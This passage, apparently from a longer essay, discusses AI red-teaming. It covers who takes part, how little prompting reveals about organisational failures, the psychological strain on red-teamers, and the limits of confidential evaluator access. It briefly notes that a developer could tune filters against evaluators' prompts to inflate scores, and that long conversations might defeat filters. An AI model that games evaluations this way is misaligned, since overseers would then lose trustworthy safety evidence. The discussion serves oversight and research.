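Singh and colleagues describe four usual steps in red-teaming: organising a group of critical thinkers, giving them access to a system, inviting them to provoke bad behaviour, and analysing the evidence to fix the faults and test future models. By the time a participant types a prompt, other people have chosen the group, the system and the form of access.

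Members of the public could therefore evaluate only systems that companies had already built, and had no direct say in those still under development. For instance, someone testing a chatbot for welfare claimants could show that it gives wrong advice about housing benefit, but the event would give them no say in whether a welfare office should use one. Singh and colleagues ask whether the public in these exercises is "an object being secured, or a resource being used".

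Wider participation does not solve this problem. Gillespie and colleagues recount how organisers at DEF CON in 2023 removed technical barriers so that novices, and even children, could attack the models. More kinds of people took part, but that alone gave them no more control over what happened to their findings. Gillespie and colleagues also worry that companies may ask marginalised communities to explain their own marginalisation and give them little in return.

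Singh and colleagues found that the events taught the public how these models work and fail, which is a benefit even if no company changes its product as a result. The study was not designed to measure how often companies make such changes, and three events are too few to show it.

The study also notes that prompting cannot reveal organisational failures. Outsiders who prompt a chatbot will not learn, for example, whether a manager ignored a warning about it. Military and security red teams often examine an organisation's routines as well as its technology, because disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger had organisational causes. Red-teamers with experience in other fields told Singh and colleagues that people who use "red-teaming" to mean only prompting overlook these lessons.

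*Organization Matters*, the interview study in China, finds that organisational resistance and inertia make red teaming less effective, and that companies overlook some subtle risks to vulnerable users until after release. A company with these problems could truthfully report that it had a red team, and its system card might look much like that of a company whose managers acted on every finding.

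### The work and its strain

Outsiders also know little about how the work affects the people who do it. A content red-teamer may spend the day trying to make a model produce racist abuse or instructions for suicide. All participants in *Organization Matters* had directly handled harmful AI-generated content.

Gillespie and colleagues compare this with content moderation on social media, which involves very similar material, including graphic violence, child abuse and self-harm. Social media companies long kept moderators out of public view, and outsiders were slow to recognise the damage to moderators' well-being. Gillespie and colleagues fear that AI companies will repeat this mistake.

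Red-teaming might be easier than moderation because the abuse in a test conversation usually has no real victim, or harder because a red-teamer has to invent the abuse as well as read it. Gillespie and colleagues' essay reports no new measurements, so the comparison is a good reason to investigate but doesn't show how many red-teamers suffer.

Employment terms probably matter. Gillespie and colleagues note that employees usually have secure jobs but may be unable to refuse a red-teaming request. When companies outsource the work to vendors with staff around the world, it is harder for outsiders to trace who does it and for workers to claim labour protections. A contractor paid by the task might also lose income by taking a break after a disturbing conversation.

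Companies may also treat their own red-teamers unfairly. *Organization Matters* cites earlier research in which technology companies treated AI ethics duties as low-status "chores" and often gave them to women and members of other under-represented groups. Managers failed to recognise much of this work, and some of the people doing it burned out. Red-teaming for bias could easily follow the same pattern, since companies may ask people targeted by a slur to judge whether a model's version of it is offensive.

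To measure the strain of red-teaming, researchers would need access to both current and former staff. Suppose that 100 people start work as red-teamers, 30 leave within a year because of distress, and seven of the 70 who stay are struggling. A survey of current staff would find that 10 percent are struggling, but 37 percent of the people who started are either struggling or left because of distress. Only the company or its vendor is likely to have a list of the people who left.

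These conditions can also affect the test results. A tester who finds child-abuse scenarios unbearable may try three and move on, and the company may then record three failed attacks as evidence that the model is safe. Someone reading only that record could not tell why there were so few attempts, but might find out by interviewing the tester.

### What confidential access can repair

One could argue that academics don't need to see the records if regulators and contracted evaluators can. Telling ten people with security clearance about a working attack is far less risky than publishing it. OpenAI uses outsiders in this way for independent tests, expert probing of its models, and reviews of how it evaluates and interprets risk. A methodology review could in principle cover every item on the checklist above.

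This argument is strong when the main concern is immediate danger. If a regulator learns that a model can help someone attack a power station, the company can fix the problem without any academic hearing about it. A regulator with the full records can also judge how much weight to give a claim of "no successes" and check whether the company's public summary is honest.

However, the terms of confidential access limit how well it works. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) notes that safety testing depends on companies voluntarily working with outside evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an approach in which developers can choose when to bring in outside assessors and how deeply those assessors test. A company may choose sensibly, but if an evaluator arrives in the last week before a release, the evaluator has little time to find problems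 and the company has little time to fix them.

*Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in evaluating proprietary systems, argues that outsiders can't fully trust an evaluation unless the evaluators also have adequate privacy. A developer that can read every prompt an evaluator sends could adjust its filters to block those prompts. The score would improve even if the model remained just as vulnerable to slightly different attacks.

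The UK AI Security Institute thinks the science is too young for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe, but that they can verify companies' claims and give companies a reason to make their models safer. A buyer who treats even a well-run confidential evaluation as a safety certificate therefore expects more from it than the institute thinks it can provide.

Confidential access also does little to correct mistakes in the tests themselves. Researchers found the near-duplicate prompts in AdvBench because anyone could download the dataset. If a company's private dataset had the same flaw, perhaps a dozen outsiders would have a chance to notice it, and they might be looking for something else. They also couldn't ask a statistician at another university to check their suspicions without the company's permission.

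Sharing red-team findings only with regulators would not help academics build better public tests. A regulator might learn that long conversations in Hindi defeat a certain kind of filter, while a doctoral student spends two years on single prompts in English. A general warning that long conversations are a weakness would be enough for the student to choose a better subject, without details of the working attack. Regulators could often publish such a warning safely.

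A hospital choosing a chatbot can't use a confidential report to compare two products, and knowing that a regulator has read the report helps only if the hospital trusts the regulator's standards. To support a general claim that a model is safe, a company could usually publish the number of attempted attacks, the testers' qualifications, the version tested and the criteria for success without publishing the attacks themselves. It might still have to withhold details of some failed attempts, since these can reveal how its defences work.

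The well-being of red-teamers is least likely to improve through these arrangements. An evaluator hired to find out whether a model can help make a biological weapon has no particular reason to ask how the company's testers are coping. A labour inspector or an academic psychologist might ask, but companies don't usually give either of them confidential access. A regulator could require companies to let independent researchers survey current and former red-teamers, including those employed by vendors, without making the companies reveal any attacks.
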